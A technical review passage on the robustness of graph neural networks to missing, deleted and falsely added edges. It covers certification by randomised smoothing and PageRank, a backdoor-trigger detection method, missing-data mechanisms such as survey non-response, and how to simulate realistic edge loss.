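Some studies compare random deletion with a "targeted" attack that removes edges by a simple rule, or *heuristic*, such as starting with the best-connected nodes. Such an attack doesn't search for the most harmful deletions, so a small gap between the two results may only mean that the rule was poor at identifying the edges the network needs.

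Goel and colleagues removed all the edges of some nodes, choosing the nodes either at random or by favouring those with high *betweenness*, which lie on many shortest paths. They scored six graph neural networks on how well the communities each network found matched the true ones. On artificial graphs, a GCN's score fell by an average of 8.2% from one removal level to the next under random removal and 7.9% under targeted removal. On citation graphs, the score of GAT, which learns its neighbour weights, fell by a total of 70% under random removal and 74% under targeted removal.

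These experiments match the share of nodes, not the number of deleted edges. Nodes with high betweenness tend to have many edges, so the targeted removal probably deleted more of them, yet it did little extra harm. At the highest level, 70% of nodes, the choice of nodes hardly matters because deleting all the edges of a random 70% leaves only about 9% of the edges in the graph. Goel and colleagues also ran Nettack and Metattack, which do search for harmful changes, but they used default settings and did not compare the attacks with an equal number of random changes.

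Mara and colleagues tested nine methods that turn each node into a vector without using labels. A simple classifier then predicts the classes from these vectors. Before training, they damaged Cora and Citeseer with a budget of 20% of the edges. The degree-based attack deletes the edges whose two ends have the most neighbours in total.

| Deleted edges | Mean F1, graph kept connected | Mean F1, disconnection allowed |
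|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.651 | 0.612 |
| Highest degree first | 0.637 | 0.606 |

Allowing the graph to become disconnected lowered the score under random deletion by 0.039, nearly three times the 0.014 gap between random deletion and the degree-based attack. If only one test had kept the graph connected, the difference in results would have reflected that rule more than the attack.

Knowing the labels didn't make the attacks much stronger either. On a university database in which no edge joined two nodes of the same type, an attack that used the labels even reduced errors. It added edges between nodes of different types, which strengthened the pattern the method was already using. Mara and colleagues say that their attacks are heuristics and weaker than optimised ones, so the small gaps in their table are not evidence that random and worst-case damage are similar.

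### A vote over thinned graphs

Random deletion can give a worst-case guarantee if it becomes part of the classifier. In *randomised smoothing*, a network classifies many copies of a graph, each with edges deleted at random, and each node gets the class predicted most often. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann developed a version that works with any graph neural network in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (2020).

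Suppose an attacker inserts $r$ edges, and the classifier deletes every edge independently with probability $p$ before each vote. All $r$ inserted edges disappear together with probability $p^r$. When they do, the thinned graph has exactly the same distribution as a thinned copy of the clean graph, so the network chooses class $y$ as often as it did before the attack. Even if class $y$ gets no votes at all in the other draws, its share satisfies

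$$s_y(\text{attacked}) \;\ge\; p^r\, s_y(\text{clean})$$

With $p = 0.9$ and a clean vote share of 0.8, class $y$ keeps at least $0.9^3 \times 0.8 \approx 0.58$ of the vote after three edges are inserted. That is still a majority, so no choice of three inserted edges can change the prediction.

For deleted edges the limit is more generous. On the clean graph, the $r$ edges that the attacker will delete already disappear together in a share $p^r$ of the draws, and those draws look exactly like thinned copies of the attacked graph. At most $1 - s_y$ of all clean votes go against class $y$. Even if every one of those votes falls in the draws without the $r$ edges,

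$$s_y(\text{attacked}) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1 - s_y(\text{clean})}{p^r}$$

The table gives the guaranteed share for $p = 0.9$ and a clean share of 0.8.

| Changed edges | All inserted | All deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| 9 | 0.31 | 0.48 |

This vote can therefore withstand any four insertions or any eight deletions. Bojchevski and colleagues point out that the deletion limit is also useful when the data may already contain false edges. If up to eight edges in the graph are false, removing them would not change the prediction.

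A few thousand draws are enough for a useful guarantee, though far too few to find a rare failure. They only have to estimate the vote share on one known graph, because the inequality then bounds the share under every attack within the budget. To allow for chance, the tester replaces the measured share with a lower confidence limit. If class $y$ wins 800 of 1,000 votes, the 99% limit is about 0.77, which lowers the guaranteed share after three insertions from 0.58 to 0.56.

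### What the guarantee costs

The guarantee covers only the voting classifier. If the same network runs once on the full graph, a single inserted edge may still change its prediction. A wrong prediction can also be guaranteed stable, so a tester should report *certified accuracy*, the share of nodes that the voting classifier labels correctly and with a guarantee for the chosen budget.

Protection against insertions requires very high deletion rates. Even when the vote is unanimous, the certificate tolerates no inserted edges at $p = 0.5$, one at 0.7 and six at 0.9. But at 0.9, a paper with four neighbours loses all of them in 66% of the draws, so most votes depend only on the paper's own words. At $p = 1$ the classifier ignores the graph, so no edge change can affect it. The same is true of the feature-only MLP, so the certified accuracy has to exceed that baseline's accuracy.

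Bojchevski and colleagues found that accuracy on Cora-ML fell as they raised the probabilities of changing edges, even though they also trained the networks on randomly changed graphs. The loss in accuracy can be smaller than a plain deletion test suggests. If a network classifies a node correctly in 60% of the graphs with randomly deleted edges, a single run is wrong 40% of the time, but a vote over many such graphs is almost always right. Measuring the actual loss therefore requires running the vote.

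Their method can also insert random edges, but only at a tiny rate. Flipping each possible link in Cora-ML with a probability of 1% would give each paper about 28 false neighbours, compared with an average of six real ones. They therefore set separate rates for deletion and insertion. Under edge changes, they could certify more nodes for APPNP than for GCN or GAT. They found insertions the hardest to certify and concluded that none of the networks was really robust to them.

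Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing*, get more from a lower deletion rate by guarding against a different attacker, who controls a few nodes and can change their features at will. Their classifier deletes edges with probability $p_d$ and hides all the features of a node with probability $p_a$. If the attacker's node is two hops away and only one path leads from it to the target, the false features get through with probability

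$$(1 - p_d)^2 (1 - p_a)$$

With $p_d = 0.31$ and $p_a = 0.794$, this is about 0.10. The attacker can move at most that share of all votes from the leading class to the runner-up, so they cannot overturn a lead of more than about 20 points.

With these settings, a smoothed GAT classified 79% of the test papers in Cora-ML correctly. But these settings don't guarantee protection against unknown inserted edges, because an attacker could use them to open more paths. Under the $p^r$ bound, a deletion rate of 0.31 doesn't cover even one inserted edge. It would therefore be a mistake to quote 79% as the accuracy of a GAT protected against structural attacks.

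Scholten and colleagues also found that attention networks gave a better combination of accuracy and guarantees than a GCN. They suspect that the GCN's degree-based weights work poorly under random deletion. Computing their guarantees on Cora-ML took about 2,000 draws and 17 seconds, while the earlier method took a million draws and up to 25 minutes.

### Finding planted edges

Random deletion can also help a defender find tampering that depends on only one or two edges. In a *backdoor* attack, an attacker attaches a small trigger, such as an extra node, to some of the training nodes and gives those nodes the same false label. The trained network then assigns that label to any node with the trigger.

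Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Inspired Defense Against Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, run a backdoored network on several copies of the graph with edges deleted at random, and flag the nodes whose predictions change most. Deleting the edge that connects a trigger to a node usually removes the false prediction. They leave out each node's own feature vector so that deletion doesn't shift the balance between a clean node's features and its neighbours'.

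At a deletion rate of 0.5, ten random draws have a 99.9% chance of removing a specific trigger edge at least once. If two edges connect the trigger to the graph, the chance that at least one draw removes both is still 94%. Deleting edges one at a time would miss this trigger because the other edge would keep it attached. Random draws succeed here because the false prediction depends on so few edges, but they would be unlikely to find an attack that needs hundreds of particular changes.

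### Teleportation and the PageRank certificate

For networks that spread predictions by personalized PageRank, a certificate can cover the ordinary prediction without random voting. In *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019) derived the first such certificate for changes to a graph's edges. It applies to close relatives of APPNP whose final scores are a linear function of PageRank.

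Let $\pi_v(u)$ be the share of time that a random walker based at $v$ spends at node $u$, and let $H_{u,y}$ be the preliminary score of $u$ for class $y$. The lead of class $y$ over class $c$ at node $v$ is

$$m_v = \sum_u \pi_v(u)\,\big(H_{u,y} - H_{u,c}\big)$$

The preliminary scores come from features alone, so an attacker who changes edges can alter only $\pi_v$. The certificate minimizes $m_v$ over all permitted changes. If this minimum is positive against every other class, no permitted change can alter the prediction.

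An algorithm called policy iteration solves this exactly in a reasonable time when each node has its own budget. It starts from some choice of edges and calculates the average lead that a walker collects from each starting node. It then changes the edges at each node that most reduce this value, within that node's budget, and recalculates until no change reduces it further. When the whole graph shares a single budget, the exact problem is NP-hard, meaning no efficient algorithm for it is known, so Bojchevski and Günnemann use an approximation that gives a valid but looser guarantee. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) extends the certificate to cases where inserting and deleting an edge use up different amounts of the budget.

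Bojchevski and colleagues later compared the PageRank certificate with smoothing on 50 papers from Cora-ML, allowing only deletions. Smoothing certified significantly more papers. However, the two guarantees apply to different classifiers, because smoothing certifies a vote over many runs while the PageRank certificate covers a single run. The comparison also used the whole-graph budget, for which the PageRank certificate has to rely on its approximation.

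The formula for $m_v$ gives a lower bound on the protection that teleportation provides. The walker returns to $v$ with probability $\alpha$ at every step, so $\pi_v(v)$ is at least $\alpha$ whatever the attacker does to the edges. If the node's own preliminary lead is 2 and no other node's is below −1, the final lead is at least $2\alpha - (1 - \alpha)$. At $\alpha = 0.5$ this bound is 0.5, so the prediction is safe against any number of edge changes. At the usual $\alpha = 0.1$ it is −0.7, which doesn't rule out a successful attack.

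## Applying the result to missing and wrong edges in real data

Edges in real data are rarely missing at random, as they are in a random deletion test. When someone ignores a survey, a whole set of friendships is missing from the data, and a fraudster hides the links that would reveal the fraud. Data can also contain false edges, as when a lab sometimes reports an interaction that doesn't exist. Such errors are seldom as harmful as an optimised attack, but they can do much more damage than deleting the same number of edges uniformly at random.

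Uniform deletion is a fair substitute for real gaps if all of these conditions hold:

- Edges go missing independently of one another.
- The chance of losing an edge has nothing to do with the degrees of the nodes it joins.
- It has nothing to do with their features or labels either.
- The record contains no false edges.
- The correct answers are the same with and without the missing edges.

Statisticians call data that meet the first three conditions *missing completely at random*. Often, though, the gaps depend on something else in the data. *Missing data in multiplex networks* (2014) gives the example of teenagers, who may be more willing than adults to reveal their relationships. If a survey also asked for ages, a tester can measure that difference and simulate it. Gaps that depend on the hidden links themselves are harder to simulate, because the links needed to measure the pattern are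 missing.

### Edges that go missing together

Social scientists have worked on this problem since the 1970s. Kossinets (2008), in *Effects of missing data in social networks*, examines three ways a study can miss links: some people don't respond, researchers draw the boundary of the network too tightly, and questionnaires limit how many friends a person may name.

Survey non-response removes several edges at once. Suppose 30% of people don't answer, and the researchers record a friendship only if both friends report it. Each friendship then survives with probability 0.7², so 51% of the edges go missing. A person with four friends loses all four edges if they don't answer, or if they answer but none of their friends does. This happens with probability $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.3^4$, or 31%. Uniform deletion of 51% of the edges would isolate the same person only 7% of the time.

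If one report is enough to record a friendship, the same non-response rate removes only 9% of the edges and isolates this person 0.2% of the time. So a tester needs to know both the recording rule and the response rate.

Setting a boundary on who is included in a graph can also remove many edges at once. Kossinets cites a study of a large high school in which more than half of the romantic relationships that pupils reported were with people outside the school. A graph of the school's pupils leaves out all of these relationships, and a pupil whose partners were all outside the school has no edges.

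A boundary can leave out a type of contact instead of a person. In an example from Kossinets, seven people belong to three overlapping groups: A, B and C; C, D and E; and D, E, F and G. An edge connects any two people who share a group, for a total of 11 edges. If the researcher overlooks the second group, C loses its edges to D and E, and the network splits in two. Deleting two of the 11 edges at random would remove these two with probability 1/55.

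Kossinets simulated missing data in a network of physicists who had written papers together. Leaving out groups made the network look more clustered than it was, meaning that a person's contacts seemed more likely to know each other. Non-response made it look less clustered, so even the direction of the error depended on how the edges went missing.

### Loss that depends on degree

Databases of protein interactions tend to cover well-studied proteins better than obscure ones. An obscure protein may have few recorded edges because few people have looked for its interactions, so the nodes with the fewest recorded edges may also be missing the largest share of their true edges.

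Suppose a quarter of a graph's edges involve poorly connected nodes and go missing 60% of the time, while the other three quarters go missing 20% of the time. The overall loss is 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20%, or 30%. Uniform deletion at 30% isolates a node with two edges 9% of the time (0.3²). Under the biased loss, a poorly connected node with two edges is isolated 36% of the time (0.6²). Among 500 such nodes, that is 180 isolated instead of 45, with the same number of missing edges.

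Questionnaires that limit how many friends people can name have the opposite bias. With a limit of three, someone with ten friends can lose seven of them, while someone with three friends loses none. Nobody who has a friend and answers the survey ends up isolated. Uniform deletion therefore overestimates the number of isolated nodes in this kind of data, though it may underestimate how many edges hubs lose.

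A deletion test also starts from a graph that is already missing edges. If a database contains 70% of the true edges and the tester deletes 30% of those, 49% of the true edges remain. The degradation curve estimates how further losses would affect accuracy, but not how accurate the network would be on the complete graph.

### Loss that depends on the label

Kossinets describes criminal networks as especially hard to map because they contain unknown people, false identities, and hidden or dormant ties. Fraudsters have the most reason to hide links between fraudulent accounts, which are same-label edges in the data.

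Suppose an account has ten neighbours, seven of which share its label. Uniform deletion leaves the expected share of same-label neighbours at 70%, as long as any neighbours remain. But if half of the same-label edges are missing and no others are, 3.5 of the remaining 6.5 neighbours share the label on average, or 54%.

Even a change from 70% to 54% can reverse many predictions. Suppose a network predicts the majority label among an account's neighbours. If each of the seven same-label edges has a 50% chance of disappearing, same-label neighbours lose their majority in 50% of cases. This removes 35% of all the account's edges on average, but uniform deletion at the same rate removes the majority in only 8% of cases.

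The harm is probably smaller if fraudsters were already hiding links in the same way when the training data were collected, since the network can learn that fraudulent accounts have few visible links to each other. It is greatest when fraudsters start hiding links after training.

### Random loss in a transaction graph

*A Systematic Evaluation Protocol of Graph-Derived Signals for Tabular Machine Learning* comes closest to testing these ideas on fraud data, though it removes edges uniformly. Its graph has 203,769 Bitcoin transactions and 234,355 edges that show the flow of money. The researchers trained several ordinary classifiers to tell illicit transactions from legitimate ones, using the features of each transaction with or without information from the graph. They recomputed the graph information each time they removed edges.

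The table shows F1 scores averaged over five classifiers, then the scores for XGBoost, a classifier that combines many decision trees, alone. "Proximity" refers to vectors that place two transactions close together if short random walks often link them.

| Input | Average, intact | 25% removed | 50% removed | XGBoost, intact | 25% removed | 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction features only | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.920 | 0.920 | 0.920 |
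| With proximity | 0.896 | 0.869 | 0.809 | 0.951 | 0.936 | 0.928 |
| With communities | 0.882 | 0.871 | 0.864 | 0.937 | 0.930 | 0.928 |
| With GNN vectors | 0.921 | 0.897 | 0.888 | 0.938 | 0.918 | 0.916 |

On average, the GNN vectors are the most robust, as the study concludes. With half of the edges gone, they keep about 60% of their advantage over the transaction features, while proximity does worse than using no graph.

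For XGBoost, the most accurate classifier, the ranking is reversed. Proximity still improves the score when half of the edges are deleted, while the GNN vectors lower it slightly. Much of the drop in proximity's average score comes from one classifier, a support vector machine, whose score falls from 0.872 to 0.556. The average is therefore a poor guide for someone who plans to use XGBoost.

The scores come from ten random seeds, which changed only the data split and the training. Each removal rate seems to have used a single random draw of edges, so the reported spreads don't show how much the scores depend on which edges were removed.

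Uniform removal isn't a very realistic error for this graph either. Bitcoin's public ledger records every transfer made on it, so a link between two criminals is more likely to be missing because they moved money through an exchange or another service that keeps its own books. People with something to hide have more reason to do that.

### What studies of missing features suggest

GNN research on data that is missing non-randomly seems to have focused on node features, with little work on edges. The results for features give good reason to distrust tests that delete edges uniformly at random, but they can't show how large the effect would be for edges.

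Ferrini, Lachi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GNNs and Missing Features*, compared ten methods for handling missing features, scoring each by the area under its curve of F1 against the share of missing values. On an artificial graph, a method called GOODIE had the best score, 0.77, when all values were equally likely to go missing. It had the worst, 0.59, when the values that best identify a class were more likely to go missing, so testing only the first case would have led to the wrong choice for the second.

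Changing which values are missing can matter more than changing how many are missing. Ferrini and colleagues trained networks on data with half of the values missing, where high values were the most likely to be missing. In most cases, these networks did worse on test data with 25% of values missing uniformly than on test data with 50% missing in the same pattern as in training.

Ferrini and colleagues also show that standard graphs can make every method look good. In Cora, 98.7% of the word features are zero, so hiding features at random mostly hides zeros. Scores on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed fell noticeably only after 85–90% of the values were hidden. Dense graphs can similarly make edge deletion look harmless.

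Missing values can also spread along the edges. *When Missingness Follows the Graph* (2026) studies failures that affect neighbouring nodes together, as when a local fault takes out several sensors. A common repair fills in each missing value from the node's neighbours, and its effectiveness changes substantially when the neighbours have lost their values too. *Drop the mask! GAMM* (2026) finds that loss patterns that depend on the graph make filled-in values markedly worse in nearly half of its test configurations. Filling in values is hardest when the loss depends on both the hidden values and the neighbours, especially in graphs whose edges tend to join dissimilar nodes.

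Ferrini and colleagues got consistently good results with missing features by giving the network an extra input that marks which values are missing. This remedy doesn't carry over to edges, because a missing feature leaves a blank in the data, while a missing edge is recorded as a 0 in the adjacency matrix, the same as a pair of nodes with no link.

### Random addition beside random deletion

Protein experiments can report interactions that aren't real, and Newman (2018), in *Estimating network structure from unreliable measurements*, notes that repeating the same measurement may give a different result. Deleting edges can't represent these false interactions, so a test for wrong edges has to add edges.

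*AdvSynGNN* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tests both random edge deletion and adversarial attack on OGBN-Proteins, a graph of 132,000 proteins. The table shows the relative change in ROC-AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

| Network | 5% deleted | 5% added | 5% deleted and 5% added | 10% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvSynGNN | −0.82% | −1.14% | −2.05% | −1.93% |
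| SGFormer | −1.95% | −2.86% | −5.12% | −4.27% |
| Graphormer | −2.78% | −3.95% | −6.41% | −5.63% |
| GCN | −3.21% | −4.83% | −7.95% | −6.74% |
| GraphGAN | −5.47% | −7.16% | −11.03% | −9.82% |

For every network, adding 5% more edges did 1.3 to 1.5 times as much harm as deleting 5% of them. The harm from doing both was roughly the sum of the two.

These losses are surprisingly large, however. The average protein in this graph has almost 600 neighbours, so 5% deletion still leaves about 570. On Amazon Photo, where products have about 31 neighbours, the GCN of Rao and colleagues lost only 0.7% with half of the edges removed. The table does not include the spread across draws, and the description of the test does not specify whether the edges were changed before or after training. The ordering of addition and deletion is plausible, but the percentages need a second test before anyone relies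 on them.

*Decoupled Structure-Feature Alignment via Alternating Optimization for Graph Learning* reports a bigger difference. Networks were trained on intact graphs, then edges equal to half the original number were removed or added at random. The paper's own method, DSAL, keeps each node's vector close to one learned from features alone.

| Network | Citeseer, intact | Half removed | Half added | Cornell, intact | Half removed | Half added |
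|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPNP | 62.1% | 57.2% | 35.6% | 22.1% | 28.1% | 25.1% |
| GAT | 60.8% | 59.5% | 47.4% | 24.8% | 22.9% | 23.7% |
| GCN | 58.9% | 57.0% | 48.4% | 28.9% | 30.0% | 28.6% |
| DSAL | 67.8% | 65.0% | 57.3% | 54.1% | 46.7% | 45.1% |

On Citeseer, APPNP lost 5 points when edges were removed and 26 when edges were added. Part of the reason is that random addition lowers homophily, the share of edges that join papers of the same class. That share is about 74% in Citeseer, but two random papers share a class only about 18% of the time. Adding 50% more edges at random therefore lowers homophily to (0.74 + 0.5 × 0.18) / 1.5, or 55%. Removing half of the edges at random leaves it at 74% on average.

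APPNP probably degrades most because it spreads information so far. After the addition, a third of the edges are false. If a walk picks edges uniformly at random and we ignore self-links, a two-step walk avoids false edges with probability (2/3)², or 44%. With APPNP's usual settings of ten steps and $\alpha = 0.1$, only about 25% of the total weight comes from walks that never cross a false edge. Teleportation returns to the node's own prediction, but 10% per step is too little to prevent this.

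The baselines in this paper are unusually weak, so the exact losses may not hold for well-trained networks. GIN scores 16.2% on the intact Citeseer graph, which is no better than guessing among six classes. GraphSAGE scores 34.4%, about half of what Rao and colleagues got. The learning rate of 0.1, ten times Kipf and Welling's, may be the cause. Deletion lowered the GCN's accuracy by only 1.9 points, from 58.9% to 57.0%, so its low final score mostly reflects its weak baseline.

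On Cornell, GCN and APPNP score slightly higher when edges are removed. The standard deviations are about 8 to 13 points, so these increases could easily be due to chance.

Some false edges improve classification. *Informative Graph Structure Learning* (Han, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines methods that add edges between similar nodes. One of them, GRCN, worked best on Cora after adding 36 times as many edges as the graph originally had. Almost none of these can be real citations, but they help because they tend to join papers on the same subject. For classification, the nodes an added edge connects can matter more than whether the edge is real. This is also why attackers prefer to insert edges between dissimilar nodes.

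### When the correct answer changes

In Cora, a missing citation doesn't change a paper's subject, so a tester can keep the labels after deleting edges. When labels depend on the links, deleting edges can make them wrong.

Bahi lists power grids among the main applications of GNNs, with transmission lines as edges. Suppose two identical lines carry 100 megawatts from a power station to a town, 50 megawatts each, and a GNN predicts the load on each line. If one line is missing from the graph because a clerk left it out of the database, the other still carries 50 megawatts, but if it is missing because a storm brought it down, the other has to carry all 100. The GNN receives the same graph in both cases, although the correct load for the remaining line is twice as high in the second.

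An ordinary deletion test would mark 50 as correct. This is right if the line is missing only from the records, but if the line is actually out, the test dangerously rewards a neural network for ignoring the loss. To test for outages, the tester must recalculate the correct loads for every damaged grid, usually with a simulator.

Removing a bond from a molecule also produces a different molecule, which may no longer have the property that the label describes. Fox and Rajamanickam's artificial graph has the same problem, since a node's class was its position in a structure that the added edges changed. Where a known rule produces the labels, a tester can score the network against the original labels to measure how it handles errors in the recorded edges, and against recalculated labels to measure how it handles real changes in the connections.

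### Edges that mislead and graphs that add nothing

Deletion can raise accuracy when neighbours usually belong to another class. Suppose a network averages a node's score of 1 with its neighbours' scores and predicts the right class if the average is positive. Neighbours of the same class score 1, the others score −1, and 30% of neighbours share the node's class. With four neighbours, the expected average is (1 − 1.6)/5, or −0.12, which gives the wrong class. With two neighbours it is (1 − 0.8)/3, or about 0.07, and with none it is 1. A rise in accuracy like this indicates that the network should have relied less on the edges, not that it is robust.

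Low homophily alone doesn't prove that edges are misleading. In the Roman-empire graph, which Han and colleagues also use, only 5% of edges join nodes of the same class. The nodes are words from an encyclopedia article, the classes are their grammatical roles, and edges join words that are next to each other or grammatically related. A word that follows an adjective is often a noun, so a neighbour with a different label can be very informative to a network that keeps a word's own vector separate from its neighbours' vectors.

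Other graphs, such as the gene networks of Coşkun and colleagues, add almost nothing to the features, so a deletion test on them can measure little. In 2025, Coupette and colleagues and Bechler-Speicher and colleagues both called for more care in choosing benchmark graphs. Ferrini and colleagues applied RINGS, a test from Coupette and colleagues, to their own four datasets.

RINGS trains networks on the original data and on deliberately spoiled versions, including one with no edges and one with random edges. It then compares the two sets of scores with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is 0 if their distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

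| Dataset | No edges | Random edges |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial graph | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Electrical sensors | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Patients | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Air-quality sensors | 0.67 | 1.00 |

All four datasets pass because the differences are statistically significant. But on two of them, some networks without edges scored about as well as networks with the real edges, while random edges always gave clearly different scores. The statistic measures how separate the two sets of scores are, not which set is higher, so a tester should also check that the original graph gives better results before using it for a deletion test.

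### Estimating how edges go missing

With a second record of the same network, researchers can delete edges in a more realistic way than uniformly at random. Suppose database B lists 3,600 protein interactions and database A contains 3,000 of them, or 83%. A then probably misses about 17% of all real interactions. Ecologists use the same reasoning, called capture–recapture, to count animals.

Splitting the overlap by type of node shows whether the loss is biased:

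| Interactions | In B | Also in A | Estimated share missing from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involving an obscure protein | 600 | 300 | 50% |
| Between well-studied proteins | 3,000 | 2,700 | 10% |
| All | 3,600 | 3,000 | 17% |

This works if B contains no false interactions and the two databases miss interactions independently. If both omit the same interactions, they overlap more than independent databases would, and the estimate is too low. False interactions in B raise the estimate. Splitting the same way by label, feature or region of the graph can reveal other biases.

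Allowing for false edges takes more data. Newman's method combines a model of the network with a model of how the measurements go wrong, and fits both together. In a simple version, a share $\omega$ of all pairs has a real edge, each measurement detects a real edge with probability $r$, and each reports a false one with probability $f$. If $k$ of $n$ independent measurements report an edge, the probability that it is real is

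$$Q = \frac{\omega\, r^k (1-r)^{n-k}}{\omega\, r^k (1-r)^{n-k} + (1-\omega)\, f^k (1-f)^{n-k}}$$

With $\omega = 0.0015$ (about right for Cora), $r = 0.7$ and $f = 0.001$, an edge that appears in one of three measurements has only a 9% chance of being real, while one that appears in two has a 99.5% chance. Even a tiny false-report rate matters in a sparse graph because so many unconnected pairs could be falsely reported as edges. *Network structure from rich but noisy data* (Newman, 2017) warns that the true network can differ greatly from a simple reading of the raw data, and false reports are one way this can happen.

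The rates needn't be known in advance. Newman's algorithm starts with a guess, calculates $Q$ for every pair, uses those probabilities to re-estimate the rates, and repeats until the rates stop changing. In this simple model, three measurements per pair are the minimum needed to determine all three rates. *Bayesian inference of network structure from unreliable data* (2020) extends the approach to many error models and shows how to check whether a model fits the data.

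### Simulating the loss and checking it

Kossinets's experiment is a good template for the simulation. The tester would treat the best available graph as complete, damage a copy as real data collection would, and compare the results on the two graphs. In the protein example, the tester would delete each interaction that involves an obscure protein with probability 0.5 and every other interaction with probability 0.1. For survey non-response, the tester would pick people at random and apply the survey's recording rule to their edges. If the record also contains false edges, the simulation should add some at the estimated rate.

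The tester should also run uniform deletion with the same number of missing edges as the realistic version. The difference between the two results measures how much the bias in which edges are missing matters. As with node deletion, the test needs more random draws when edges are lost in groups.

Newman's method allows another kind of simulation because it gives a probability for every possible graph. The tester can draw a few hundred graphs from this distribution, run the trained network on each, and count how often each prediction changes. This estimates how much uncertainty in the recorded graph affects the predictions.

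To check the simulation, the tester needs an incomplete and a fuller record of the same nodes, such as a database in January and the same database after a year of corrections. Suppose a network with fixed weights scores 80% with the fuller record and 74% with the January one, so the real gaps lower its score by 6 points. If realistic deletion from the fuller record predicts a drop of 5 points and uniform deletion predicts 2, the realistic simulation is more accurate. The tester should estimate the pattern of missing edges on one part of the graph and check it on another, because a pattern checked against the same gaps it was fitted to will look more accurate than it is.

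Two snapshots can differ because the record improved or because the world changed. For example, a friendship that began in June was not a missing edge in January. Where edges have dates, the comparison should include only those that already existed when the first snapshot was taken. Both runs should also use the same labels, because an account that looked honest in January may have turned out to be fraudulent by December.

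With only one record, a tester can't estimate the pattern of loss but can still try several. Separate runs could each remove 30% of the edges: uniformly, mostly from low-degree nodes, mostly from hubs, or mostly between nodes with the same label. If accuracy falls by about the same amount in each run, the pattern probably matters little for that network. If it falls by 2 points in one run and 15 in another, the tester should report the whole range and find out which pattern is closest to the real one before anyone relies on the network.
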